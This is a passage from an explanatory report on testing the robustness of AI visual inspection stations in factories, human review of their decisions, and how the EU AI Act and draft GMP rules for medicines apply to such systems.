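The factory can't use the eight calibration images to set a new threshold either, because the correction has made their features identical and their scores don't reflect how other good parts will vary. It needs more good parts from the new lot to set the threshold. By Deng's calculation, limiting false rejects to 1% would take hundreds of them.

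## How can robustness be tested before and after installation?

Before an inspection station goes into service, engineers can deliberately change the lighting, tilt the parts it inspects, and count the errors. Once it is running, they have to detect unplanned changes. They can calculate the sample sizes for these tests using probability theory. The published evidence on simulated changes comes from benchmarks, while the case for most checks on running lines is based on arithmetic and engineering practice.

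### A test plan for one station

The test plan starts with a proposed operating envelope, the range of light, pose and surface conditions in which the station has to work. For example, engineers at a station that inspects metal brackets for scratches might expect the lamp's output to stay between 70% and 110% of its original value and the brackets to tilt by up to 1 degree either way. Daylight might range from none to direct sun, and the metal might be dry or oily. Engineers can test specific limits like these, but "normal factory lighting" is too vague to test.

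The four factors have three settings each, which makes 81 combinations. Nine of these are enough to include every pair of settings from different factors, which engineers call pairwise coverage. The table gives invented results for nine such conditions, each using the same 300 defective and 300 good brackets.

| Condition | Lamp | Daylight | Tilt | Surface | Escapes | False rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
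| 1 | 100% | None | 0° | Dry | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 100% | Overcast | −1° | Light oil | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 100% | Sun | +1° | Heavy oil | 4 | 21 |
| 4 | 70% | None | −1° | Heavy oil | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 70% | Overcast | +1° | Dry | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 70% | Sun | 0° | Light oil | 19 | 14 |
| 7 | 110% | None | +1° | Light oil | 0 | 7 |
| 8 | 110% | Overcast | 0° | Heavy oil | 1 | 10 |
| 9 | 110% | Sun | −1° | Dry | 2 | 12 |

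Across all nine conditions, 1.2% of the defective brackets escape, but the rate is 6.3% in condition 6, so the test report should name that condition as the worst for escapes. Condition 3 is the worst for false rejects, at 7%.

A dim lamp and direct sun each cause few escapes in the other conditions, so the combination probably causes the escapes in condition 6. That condition also includes light oil, and the engineers can check whether the oil contributes by repeating the test with dry brackets. They should use new brackets, because the worst of several results is often partly due to chance. If the problem persists, they can shade the station, replace the lamp earlier or exclude the combination from the envelope.

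Pair-wise coverage can miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once, and it doesn't isolate the effect of each factor. A draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, circulated for comment by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC, 2025), requires testers to measure each change separately where possible, as well as in meaningful combinations. For the bracket station, the separate measurements add eight conditions in which only one factor differs from normal, for a total of 17. At one photograph every two seconds, the 10,200 photographs take just under six hours, plus the time to change the settings.

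The draft also describes "minimal pairs", two images that differ only in the condition under test. Photographing the same bracket dry and then oiled produces such a pair. Testing a new supplier's finish requires a separate set of brackets, so any difference in the results may also come from the brackets themselves.

Before the test, the engineers should set the acceptable error rates and choose the threshold using brackets that are not in the test. They should keep that threshold the same in every condition. If they adjust it after seeing the results, the test no longer predicts how the station will perform on new parts.

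Using the test images to decide when to stop training can also inflate a result. Baitieva and colleagues criticise papers that do this, and used separate validation images in their own experiment. On VAD, the set of real production defects, stopping early raised SimpleNet's image AUROC from 68.4% to 82.5%. Because the stopping point can have such a large effect, choosing it with the test images could make a detector look much better than it is.

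### How many parts the test needs

Deng's calculation for false rejects also works for escapes. If a station misses a share p of defective parts, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the chance of missing none of n independent ones falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 defective parts if the system catches all of them, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one of the 300 escapes, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about 1.6%. Keeping that bound at 1% takes about 470 parts if one escapes, or 630 if two do.

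Photographing the same part repeatedly doesn't increase the number of independent parts tested. Thirty defective brackets photographed ten times each produce 300 images, but the upper bound on the miss rate is still about 10%. If 5% of the line's defects are fine scratches that the station always misses, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 brackets has one, no matter how many photographs are taken. For the same reason, 300 brackets tested in 17 conditions do not count as 5,100 brackets. Brackets scratched by the same worn tool in the same hour may not be fully independent either.

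### When real defects are scarce

Collecting 300 defective parts for a test takes six days on a line that makes 50 a day, but ten months on a line that makes one a day. At the slower rate, collecting 3,000 takes more than eight years. The parts have to come from manual inspection, later tests or customer returns, because the station's own reject bin contains none of the defective parts it missed. A test using only parts from that bin would make the station look better than it is.

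Engineers can create test defects by deliberately scratching good parts, but the results apply only to that kind of scratch. According to Baitieva and colleagues, a real product may have more than 20 types of defect, while most recent public datasets contain only four or five. The test report should therefore list real and artificial defects separately.

Engineers can use artificial scratches to find the smallest defect a station can detect. If they cut scratches 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 mm wide, the station may detect those as narrow as 0.1 mm in normal light but only the 0.4 mm ones in the worst condition. This result doesn't depend on how common each width is in production, but it doesn't give an escape rate.

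A factory with few real defects may do better to keep them for testing than to use them for training. Baitieva and colleagues trained two supervised detectors, DevNet and DRA, with 1,000 defective images from the VAD dataset. DevNet reached an AUROC of 89.0% and DRA 88.6%, while PatchCore reached 88.0% without training on any defective images. With the threshold set to let 2% of defective parts escape, DevNet passed 12.5% of the good parts and DRA passed 21.3%. MMR, which was also trained only on good parts, passed 27.6%. Other supervised methods might make better use of the defective images.

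If these sources still provide too few parts, the factory can only make a weaker claim. For example, if the station catches all 40 real defective parts in a test, the factory can claim a miss rate below about 7%. People can continue to inspect the parts that the station passes until more defects accumulate.

### Simulated and physical changes

Software can alter stored images to imitate new conditions before anyone builds the station. Baitieva and colleagues applied seven such transformations to the test images of 12 products.

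| What it imitates | Transformation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Camera motion and quality | Blur | Standard deviation of 0.1 to 1.5 pixels |
| Camera motion and quality | Random noise | Scale of 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Lighting | Brightness, contrast and saturation | Each multiplied by 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Lighting | Random shadows | Three layers |
| Camera position | Rotation | Up to 5° either way |
| Camera position | Cropping | 80% to 100% of the image kept |
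| Camera position | Perspective distortion | Scale of 0.2 |

The program applied one transformation, or two from different groups, to each image. For comparison, the researchers ran the same eight detectors on AeBAD-S, a set of aero-engine blade images for which photographers physically changed the background, lighting and camera angle. The table shows the image AUROC.

| Detector | 12 products, unaltered | 12 products, simulated changes | Blades, no change | Blades, physical changes |
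|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| RD | 90.7% | 48.6% | 80.7% | 77.0% |
| MMR | 91.2% | 65.2% | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| CSFlow | 87.9% | 59.4% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| MSFlow | 87.9% | 53.6% | 62.2% | 50.7% |
| SimpleNet | 80.7% | 56.5% | 60.4% | 52.1% |
| DRAEM | 77.6% | 52.4% | 59.6% | 54.8% |
| GLASS | 86.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 55.6% |

The average loss was 28 percentage points under the simulated changes and 7 under the physical ones. This gap doesn't show that simulated changes are generally harsher, because the products differ and several detectors were already so close to chance on the blades that their scores could not fall much further. Some of the simulated changes were also extreme. Halving the brightness is a bigger change than the lamp ageing that the bracket station allows for, and cropping can cut off a defect near the edge of the image.

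The way the images were mixed may also explain part of the gap. In the simulated test, a heavily altered good image was compared with a lightly altered defective one. For the blades, the researchers averaged the results over the three kinds of physical change.

In Amazon's RobustAD tests, by contrast, PatchCore lost far more performance under physical changes than under simulated ones. A simulation can therefore be too harsh or too mild. Engineers can check a simulation of dimmer lighting by photographing a few parts under a lamp they have actually dimmed and comparing the anomaly scores. If the real change raises the scores by 3 points and the simulated one by 1, the simulation is a poor substitute.

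The size of the loss also depends on the product. Baitieva and colleagues recalculated PatchCore's threshold from the altered images so that 2% of defective parts would escape. The share of good parts that PatchCore passed fell from 39.0% to 0.7% on eight products from Real-IAD, but only from 16.5% to 13.0% on VAD. Because the threshold was recalculated, these figures don't show how many errors a station would make if it kept its old threshold.

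### Repeatability and agreement

Manufacturers check their gauges with measurement system analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in results comes from the measurement rather than the parts. For a pass/fail station, they use it to check whether the station gives the same result each time it inspects the same part, and whether that result is correct.

To test repeatability, an operator sends the same part through the station several times, removing and replacing it each time, because rerunning the software on a stored photograph would usually produce the same score. Parts with scores near the threshold are the most informative. Suppose the threshold is 13.3, a part's average score is 13.0, and its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The station rejects the part in about 27% of runs, so it gives the same decision five times in a row about 20% of the time.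 A part with an average score of 10 and the same variation passes practically every time.

An inspection station can give repeatable results that are wrong. For example, if saturation in the image hides a scratch, the station may pass the part on every run. Engineers therefore also compare the station's decisions on a set of parts (say, 200) with a reference, such as an examination under a microscope.

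| | Defective by the reference | Good by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Station rejects | 90 | 6 |
| Station passes | 10 | 94 |

The station agrees with the reference on 184 parts, or 92%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of decisions were unrelated. The station rejects 48% of the parts and the reference 50%, so pₑ = 0.48 × 0.50 + 0.52 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

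Kappa depends on the share of parts that are defective. If the same station, with the same error rates, inspects 1,000 parts, 50 of them defective, agreement rises to 93.8% but kappa falls to 0.56. Kappa also weights escapes and false rejects equally, so the report should give both error rates beside it.

The reference can be wrong too. Baitieva and colleagues cite research in which human inspectors missed up to 25% of some defect types. If the station catches a scratch that the reference inspector overlooked, its correct decision appears in the table as a false reject. Engineers often complete this analysis in a day or two, so it can miss errors that appear only as the lamp ages or the seasons change.

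### Checks on a running line

At the start of each shift, an operator can run known good and known defective parts through the station. This quickly reveals a dead lamp or a badly wrong threshold, but it can miss smaller problems. Suppose the operator runs five defective parts after a lighting change. If the change gives each one a 40% chance of passing inspection, the station catches all five only about 8% of the time, so the check usually exposes the problem. If the chance is 10%, the station catches all five 59% of the time and the operator sees nothing wrong.

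Checking the station with known parts works better if their defects are ones it only just detects and their scores are recorded. If the detection threshold is 13.3, a fall in score from 16 to 14 is a warning even though the station still detects the defect. But known parts don't show how the station will handle a new kind of defect or a new supplier's finish, and they get scratched over time. A lamp that fails an hour after the check may also go unnoticed until the next shift.

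Between checks, a program can continuously track the brightness of a reference patch and the distribution of anomaly scores. Suppose good parts have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and a change in the light raises the average by 0.5. Over 400 parts, that increase is five times the standard error of the average. The expected number of false rejects rises only from about 20 to 32, which is harder to notice than the change in the average score. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that most anomaly detectors could serve as drift alarms in this way, but they did not measure how often such an alarm would be right.

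Monitoring can miss a change that affects only defective parts. If 50 of 10,000 parts are defective and their average score falls from 16 to 10, the overall average falls by just 0.03, even though most of the defects now go undetected. Brightness can also stay constant while daylight replaces lost lamplight. A new batch of plastic, however, may set off the alarm without causing any errors, so someone has to inspect the parts before changing the threshold.

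Auditing passed parts is the only direct way to look for escapes. An inspector would have to re-examine about 1,360 of 9,771 passed parts, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 escapes. At 100 parts a day, that takes about two weeks. Choosing parts with scores just below the threshold finds some escapes sooner, but it misses defects that the camera didn't record, because those parts score like good ones. An audit should therefore include random parts and use a different light or instrument from the station's.

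### Retesting after a change

A planned change calls for a new test before production resumes, and the kind of change determines which images the engineers need.

- **New lamp or camera:** Engineers have to photograph the test parts again, because stored images show the old light and the old viewpoint. More detail doesn't always help. When Baitieva and colleagues increased the input from 256 to 512 pixels a side, PatchCore's average AUROC rose from 91.6% to 94.1%, but RD's fell from 90.7% to 82.5%.
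- **New supplier:** The test needs good and defective parts from that supplier, since the old ones have the old finish.
- **New model:** Stored images are enough for a first comparison, which should go part by part. If the old model missed four defects and the new one misses three, the new one may still pass two that the old one caught.

Retraining is also risky if the factory uses passed parts without checking them, because some may be defective. When Baitieva and colleagues replaced 4% of the good training images with defective ones, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 89.2% to 87.3%. When they replaced 16%, it fell to 84.7%.

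Retesting can't catch a change that nobody reports, such as a supplier's switch to a cheaper alloy. A purchasing contract can require notice of such changes, and the score monitor may reveal any that still go unreported.

### What the standards and guidelines ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks in general. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is an overview without requirements. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check whether a network's answer stays the same within stated limits. It requires a set of clearly defined attributes to describe the inputs, much like the bracket station's envelope.

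Part 2 includes an example of a proof that a network gives the same label to every version of an image rotated by up to 5 degrees. The proof covers all those rotations, including ones a test would have left out, but only for that one image. Rotating an image also differs from tilting a shiny part, because tilting changes where highlights fall on the part. According to the standard, formal methods can have trouble with large networks.

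Part 3, which covers statistical tests, was still a draft in February 2026, according to the British standards body's listing, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (BSI, 2026). The draft requires developers to justify their limits and set them before the test. After installation, they must regularly collect representative data, more often where the risk is higher, and apply the same limits. They must also check whether moving the network to different hardware changes its results. The draft sets no acceptable escape rate or minimum number of parts.

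Under one of its criteria, a system counts as robust if its performance falls by less than a chosen amount when conditions change. A station that misses 10% of defects in normal light and 11% in dim light would meet a limit of two percentage points, even if missing 10% is unacceptable. A factory therefore also needs an absolute limit on missed defects in every condition.

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) gives more detailed advice on coverage in its voluntary *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023), which sets requirements at three levels. At the second level, developers should in principle achieve pair-wise coverage of particularly important risk factors and decide the test criteria before validation. They should also monitor the system in use and rerun the original tests before installing a retrained model. If a combination has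 too little data, they may relax the coverage, but they must record what the test of the complete system still has to check.

The separate stability requirement in AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* is less useful for lighting. At the second level, it calls for tests on images with small amounts of added noise, which is very different from the effect of a dimmed lamp. A factory has to list lighting as a risk factor for the tests to cover it. The English text is the third edition. The guideline's web page lists a fourth, published in Japanese in December 2023, with the English version still to come.

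AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) works through a fictional inspection project using 7,348 real photographs of cast pump impellers. It divides brightness, contrast and exposure into ten ranges each, which gives 30 cases for single properties, 300 for pairs and 1,000 for all three. The test set has only 715 images, so at least 285 of the 1,000 cases must be empty. The cases for pairs average about seven images each, four or five of them defective. Even if the model caught all five defects in one of these cases, the upper bound on its miss rate for that case would be 45%.

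The guide's ranges also describe the images rather than the physical conditions at the station that produced them. A dark photograph may come from a weak lamp, a short exposure or a darker alloy, and the guide can put all three in the same case. To find out which of these changes the station tolerates, engineers still have to test each one separately by dimming the lamp, shortening the exposure and photographing the darker alloy.

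## When does human oversight help, and when is it required?

People can review the parts an inspection station rejects, decide low-confidence cases, audit parts it has passed, and stop or recalibrate it. They can correct an error only if they see the part or other evidence of the problem.

| Job | What the person sees | Errors the person can correct | Errors that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing rejects | Rejected parts | False rejects | All escapes |
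| Deciding uncertain cases | Parts with scores near the threshold | False rejects and escapes near the threshold | Escapes with ordinary scores |
| Auditing passed parts | A sample of passed parts | Escapes in the sample | Escapes outside the sample |
| Stopping or recalibrating | Scores, counts and images from many parts | Later errors with the same cause | Errors that leave the scores and counts unchanged |

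A person who reviews only the parts the system rejects never sees escapes, which are defective parts the system accepts. In the 10,000-part example, the lighting change increased escapes tenfold but slightly reduced the number of parts the reviewer had to check.

A reviewer can also create escapes by passing defective parts that the system correctly rejected. On an ordinary day in the example, 48 of the 247 rejects are real defects. If the reviewer mistakes 20% of those 48 for good parts, about ten go back on the line and the day's escapes rise from 2 to about 12.

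### When the model is wrong but not uncertain

Sending uncertain cases to a person works if the model's errors have scores near the threshold. In the earlier invented example, good parts average 10, defective parts average 16, both have a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is 13.3. In a batch of 10,000 parts with 50 defective ones, a person who decides every part scoring between 12.3 and 14.3 would review about 1,100 parts, eight of them defective. Only one or two defective parts would score below 12.3 and pass without review.

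A new lamp then saturates the images, so defective parts score the same on average as good ones. About 44 of the 50 defective parts now score below 12.3. The person still sees about 1,100 parts, but only five or six of them are defective.

Classifiers have the same weakness. When a network chooses between two answers, it usually calculates its confidence in the leading one as

c = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m is the margin between their scores. If "defective" leads by 3, the confidence is 95%. If glare reverses the scores so that "good" leads by 3, the confidence is still 95%. The number reflects how far the image lies from the decision boundary, not whether the boundary is in the right place. On the glass-bottle line, a confidence limit let through about 93% of the network's wrong answers.

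Stopping the station can prevent more errors than any decision about a single part. A reviewer who has just cleared fifty parts with the same reflection is well placed to notice the cause, but needs the authority to halt the line or call someone who can. Raising the threshold reduces the number of rejected parts more quickly, but in the earlier example it let more than half of the defects pass.

### How reliable are human inspectors?

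In 2012 Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories reviewed inspection research going back to the 1950s. Error rates of 20% to 30% were common, and inspectors missed defects more often than they rejected good parts. Inspectors differed widely from one another, and their ability to detect defects changed over time. These rates come from many kinds of task, so they are only a rough guide to any one factory.

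Rare defects are easier to miss, even for an inspector who is not tired. In an invented example, an inspector forms an impression of how suspicious each part looks. For good parts, these impressions follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For defective parts, the mean is 3. An inspector who wants to make as few errors as possible should reject parts above the cut-off

x = d/2 + ln(g/b) / d

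where d is the gap of 3 and g/b is the number of good parts for each defective one. The table applies this to three sets of parts from the 10,000-part example.

| Parts to inspect | Good parts per defective part | Cut-off | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects on an ordinary day | 4 | 1.97 | 15% |
| Rejects after a lighting change raises false rejects | 21 | 2.51 | 31% |
| Passed parts after a lighting change raises escapes | 488 | 3.56 | 71% |

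The inspector's eyesight is the same in every row. Misses increase because a slightly suspicious part is more likely to be good when defects are rare. Real inspectors don't calculate a cut-off, but someone who has cleared hundreds of good parts in a row may similarly come to demand stronger evidence before rejecting a part.

This also weakens audits. In the earlier calculation, an auditor who checked 1,360 passed parts had a 95% chance of finding at least one of 20 escapes, assuming the auditor recognised every defect. If the auditor misses 71% of defects, the chance falls to about 56%.

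A factory can counteract the effect by telling inspectors how much worse a missed defect is than a false reject. If they treat a missed defect as 20 times worse, the cut-off in the second row falls to about 1.5 and they miss 7% of the defects, but they also confirm the rejection of about 65 good parts. A supervisor can also mix known defective parts into the pile, which makes defects less rare and shows how many the inspectors miss.

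Physical strain adds to the problem. *Sample records for visual inspection process*, a collection of research abstracts, describes a factory where inspection problems cost $298,240 a year in rejected products. The factory reduced the use of magnifying glasses, replaced inspection templates that caused glare, and introduced a fixed viewing sequence. It also stopped inspecting components that an electrical test already covered. Inspectors had less eye strain and fewer headaches, and customers found a lower percentage of defects. The factory made all these changes together, so it is unclear which ones helped.

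### One hour of review or four

A person who spends 15 seconds on each part needs 62 minutes to review the 247 rejects from an ordinary day. When the lighting change adds false rejects and brings the total to 1,043, the review takes 4 hours and 21 minutes. Factories want the station because inspecting all 10,000 parts by hand would take almost 42 hours.

If the factory still allows only one hour, the reviewer has about 3.5 seconds for each of the 1,043 parts. That is hardly enough time to pick up a part, tilt it to the light and put it in the right bin. The reviewer will have to look less carefully, leave parts for the next shift or scrap some without checking them.

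About 95% of these rejects are good parts, so a reviewer who cleared every one without looking would usually be right. Nothing at the station would reveal the mistakes, because wrongly cleared parts leave with the good ones. By the calculation above, the rarer defects alone would raise the number of wrongly cleared parts from about 7 to 15. Haste and fatigue would probably add more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research, reports a similar problem in hospitals, where frequent false alarms increased the burden of checking.

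A second reviewer could catch some of the mistakes. If two people each miss 31% of the defects and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 10% of the defects. But faint scratches are hard for everyone to see, so the two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. The second check also nearly doubles the work.

A better plan is to decide in advance how many rejects the reviewers can check carefully. In two hours a day, they can review 480 parts. If the station rejects more than that in a day, the factory should stop it and look for the cause instead of asking the reviewers to hurry.

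### What happened when factory workers saw the AI's score

Even with enough time, reviewers have to decide how far to trust the machine. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* with experienced workers at a Siemens electronics factory in Zug, Switzerland. The workers judged 200 images of circuit boards, 172 of good boards and 28 of boards with defects, including missing, wrong and faulty components.

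An AI model gave each image a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the model could be wrong, but did not tell them how accurate it was. They randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, which colours the areas that differ most from a good board. The heatmap came from the same system and did not make the model more accurate.

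The workers had 35 minutes, or about 10 seconds an image. Of the 56 who took part, six ran out of time, and the researchers excluded two who had approved every board. The remaining 48 averaged 13.8 years of work experience and made 9,600 judgements.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards passed and the share of defective boards rejected. The error counts in the table were calculated from the published rates, and the workers' counts are averages per person.

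| Who decided | Defective boards passed, out of 28 | Good boards rejected, out of 172 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 | 95.6% |
| Workers with the score | 5.0 | 8.3 | 88.6% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 2.0 | 0.7 | 96.3% |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0) and the share of defects caught by 11.0 points (3.6 to 18.4). Workers in both groups took about 5 seconds per decision on average.

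Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone. Their main problem was trusting the model too little. They overruled 6.5% of its correct answers, compared with 1.4% in the heatmap group. When a board has no obvious fault, a worker who sees only a low score can't check the reason for it, while a heatmap shows the worker where to look.

The workers with heatmaps were slightly more accurate than the AI, and 73.1% of them beat it. On average, they caught no more defects than the AI did. Their advantage came from clearing good boards that it had flagged.

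Senoner and colleagues also report that workers corrected 96.9% of the AI's wrong answers with heatmaps and 86.4% without. The AI's published rates imply that it made only five errors on the 200 images, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well people correct a model's mistakes, and even weaker evidence of how well they correct mistakes that share a cause, such as a new lamp.

The experiment did not test a change in light or viewpoint. Defects appeared in 14% of the images, far more often than in the 10,000-part example, and the task lasted half an hour instead of a shift. No group of workers did the task without AI, so the results don't show how accurate people would have been on their own. Senoner has since moved to EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers, but the team registered its hypotheses before the experiment.

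After a lighting change, a heatmap might help reviewers clear false rejects, because they could see that the coloured area is only a reflection. It would be little help with missed defects, because if the image of a scratch is saturated, the model detects nothing unusual there and the heatmap stays blank.

### Trusting the machine too much

In the second half of their study, Senoner and colleagues asked 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again raised balanced accuracy, from 79.1% to 83.8%. But the radiologists overruled 50.8% of the AI's wrong answers with heatmaps, compared with 57.7% without them. A convincing heatmap may have led some of them to accept a wrong answer, although Senoner and colleagues did not report whether the difference could be due to chance.

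Experiments outside factory inspection have found more over-reliance than the factory study did. They show how people can respond to a machine's advice, but they do not measure how often inspectors respond that way.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Showing people its output raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but made no significant difference on those it got wrong. People adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. If a factory sends uncertain parts to a reviewer along with the model's verdict, the reviewer could likewise accept wrong verdicts on the parts that most need independent judgement.

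Explanations do not reliably help people judge when to rely on an AI system. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), visual explanations did not significantly improve this judgment, but showing the system's confidence did. Relying on confidence could be risky after a change in lighting, since it may stay high when the answer is wrong. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), explanations that contrast the possible answers make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject good advice.

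Reviewers' incentives also affect how well they oversee inspection. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 people in which changing the incentives significantly reduced over-reliance. It also warns that badly designed incentives can make decisions worse. For example, a factory that pays reviewers by the number of parts they clear encourages them to agree quickly with whichever verdict takes less effort.

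Being watched can make people rely less on a machine's advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), every worker became more accurate with help from an AI model that was right 85% of the time. But only 24.7% beat the model's accuracy, and that share fell to 18.5% when a human-resources specialist could see how much they had relied on it. Managers who check how often reviewers agree with the machine could therefore lead them to disagree just for appearances. Testing reviewers on parts whose condition is already known would be better.

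Making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer can encourage independent judgement. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes research on such "cognitive forcing functions". At an inspection station, the screen could hide the score until the reviewer has entered a verdict. This won't work if the pile contains only rejects, because the reviewer already knows the machine's result. Mixing in some passed parts removes that clue and also lets the reviewer check a small sample of the machine's passes.

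### Full automation or human review?

*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, describes current practice as ranging from traditional human inspection to fully automated detection. The best balance between the two depends on the consequences of each error and how stable the conditions are.

The case for full automation is strongest when escapes are expensive and good parts are cheap. If the invented factory scraps all 247 rejects without review, it loses 199 good parts and has 2 escapes. A reviewer who recognises every good part but misses 20% of the defects saves the 199 parts and releases about ten more defective ones. Review is worthwhile only if an escape costs less than about 21 good parts, even before counting the reviewer's wages. If the reviewer misses 7% of the defects, as the Siemens workers with heatmaps did, the limit rises to about 59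 good parts.

Letting through one contaminated vial of medicine may be far worse than scrapping 59 good ones, so automatic scrapping could be the safer choice. A cooker hood with a suspected scratch is worth a second look because the hood is expensive and the scratch harms nobody. The vial machine has 500 milliseconds to judge each strip, so a person could not take part in the original decision but could review rejected strips later.

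People have an advantage when something has changed. A reviewer holding the part can turn it until a reflection moves, wipe off an oil film or look at a hole from above. These checks are impossible with only a stored photograph, and neither the reviewer nor the model can see a scratch that the camera failed to record. But people can still recognise a kind of fault in photographs that is new to the model, as the experts did with the smudged ice-lolly sticks.

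According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, human-AI teams often do worse than their best member would alone, but they are more likely to do better when the person is more accurate than the AI. In stable conditions, a well-tested station may be more accurate than its reviewer, as the Siemens model was. After a change of lamp or supplier, the reviewer may be more accurate. A factory with few reviewers could therefore schedule more of their time for the days after a planned change, and use regular audits to look for unplanned ones.

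The healthcare evidence is generally more favourable to human review. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI help reported positive outcomes. But those studies measured whether AI helps people, so they don't settle whether adding a person would help a factory's AI inspection station that is already accurate.

### When is an inspection system high-risk under EU law?

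The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, and overrule or stop the system. The article does not require a person to check every decision.

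Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in itself or its surroundings. For a high-risk vision system, those surroundings presumably include the lighting.

Articles 14 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act don't cover ordinary quality inspection, such as checking cooker hoods for scratches or wooden sticks for smudged prints. The articles apply to high-risk systems. An AI system connected with a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, a system used solely for non-safety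 aspects of quality control is not a safety component.

The same amendment adds that a system does count as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot's working area and slows or stops the robot to prevent injury. If an inspection cell used one AI system both to find scratches and to protect its operators, the quality-control exemption would not apply, because quality control would not be the system's sole use.

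It is less clear whether the high-risk rules cover inspection of safety-critical parts. If a station passes a cracked brake disc, a driver could be hurt, so this is not a "non-safety" aspect of quality control. However, the European Commission's draft describes a safety component as part of the regulated product, and the inspection model is not part of the car. Someone could still argue that the model is a component of the inspection machine and that its failure endangers drivers. Neither the draft nor the amendment discusses this case. For the high-risk rules to apply, the station would also have to be a machine that needs an independent assessment, so it probably falls outside them, but a brake manufacturer should get legal advice before relying on that.

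| System | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Finds cosmetic scratches on finished products | Not high-risk |
| Stops a robot when a person comes too close | Safety component; high-risk if the machine needs an independent assessment |
| Finds cracks in brake discs before delivery | Probably not high-risk, but unsettled |
| Inspects vials of medicine | Probably not high-risk; separate rules for medicines apply |

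The European Commission published its draft for consultation before the July amendment, and the draft cannot change the law. The draft excluded non-safety quality control from its list of safety functions, and the amendment has since added a similar exclusion to the Act.

### Dates and the rules for machinery

Under the European Union's amendment, the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. A system on the market by then must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether retraining an inspection model on images taken under a new lamp would be a significant change.

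For machinery, the duties will come through the Machinery Regulation. The amendment moved that regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex where most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 15, does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with risks at work, says a manufacturer should in principle need only one assessment for a machine and its AI safety component.

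Article 4 of the AI Act does cover ordinary inspection, because it applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of them. The July amendment clarifies that companies do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Teaching reviewers that a lighting change can produce high-confidence errors would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

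A factory not covered by the high-risk rules still has to meet the safety laws that cover its products. Its customers can also set accuracy requirements, as Faurecia's customer did for exhaust welds.

### Medicines

Medicine factories in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. Annex 11 of the guidelines covers computerised systems, and the EU is preparing an Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. The draft of Annex 22 published by PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, covers trained models in critical applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. This appears to include models that decide which vials to reject.

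The draft applies to static models, which do not adapt during use. It has separate sections on explainability, confidence and operation, which all matter to a person who must judge a model's output.

Annex 22 is not yet in force. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 public comments on the draft and was still revising it in February 2026. The agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July to collect expert evidence, and it plans to publish the annex in early 2027, according to its June minutes. Until then, factories can use the draft to prepare, but its requirements may change.
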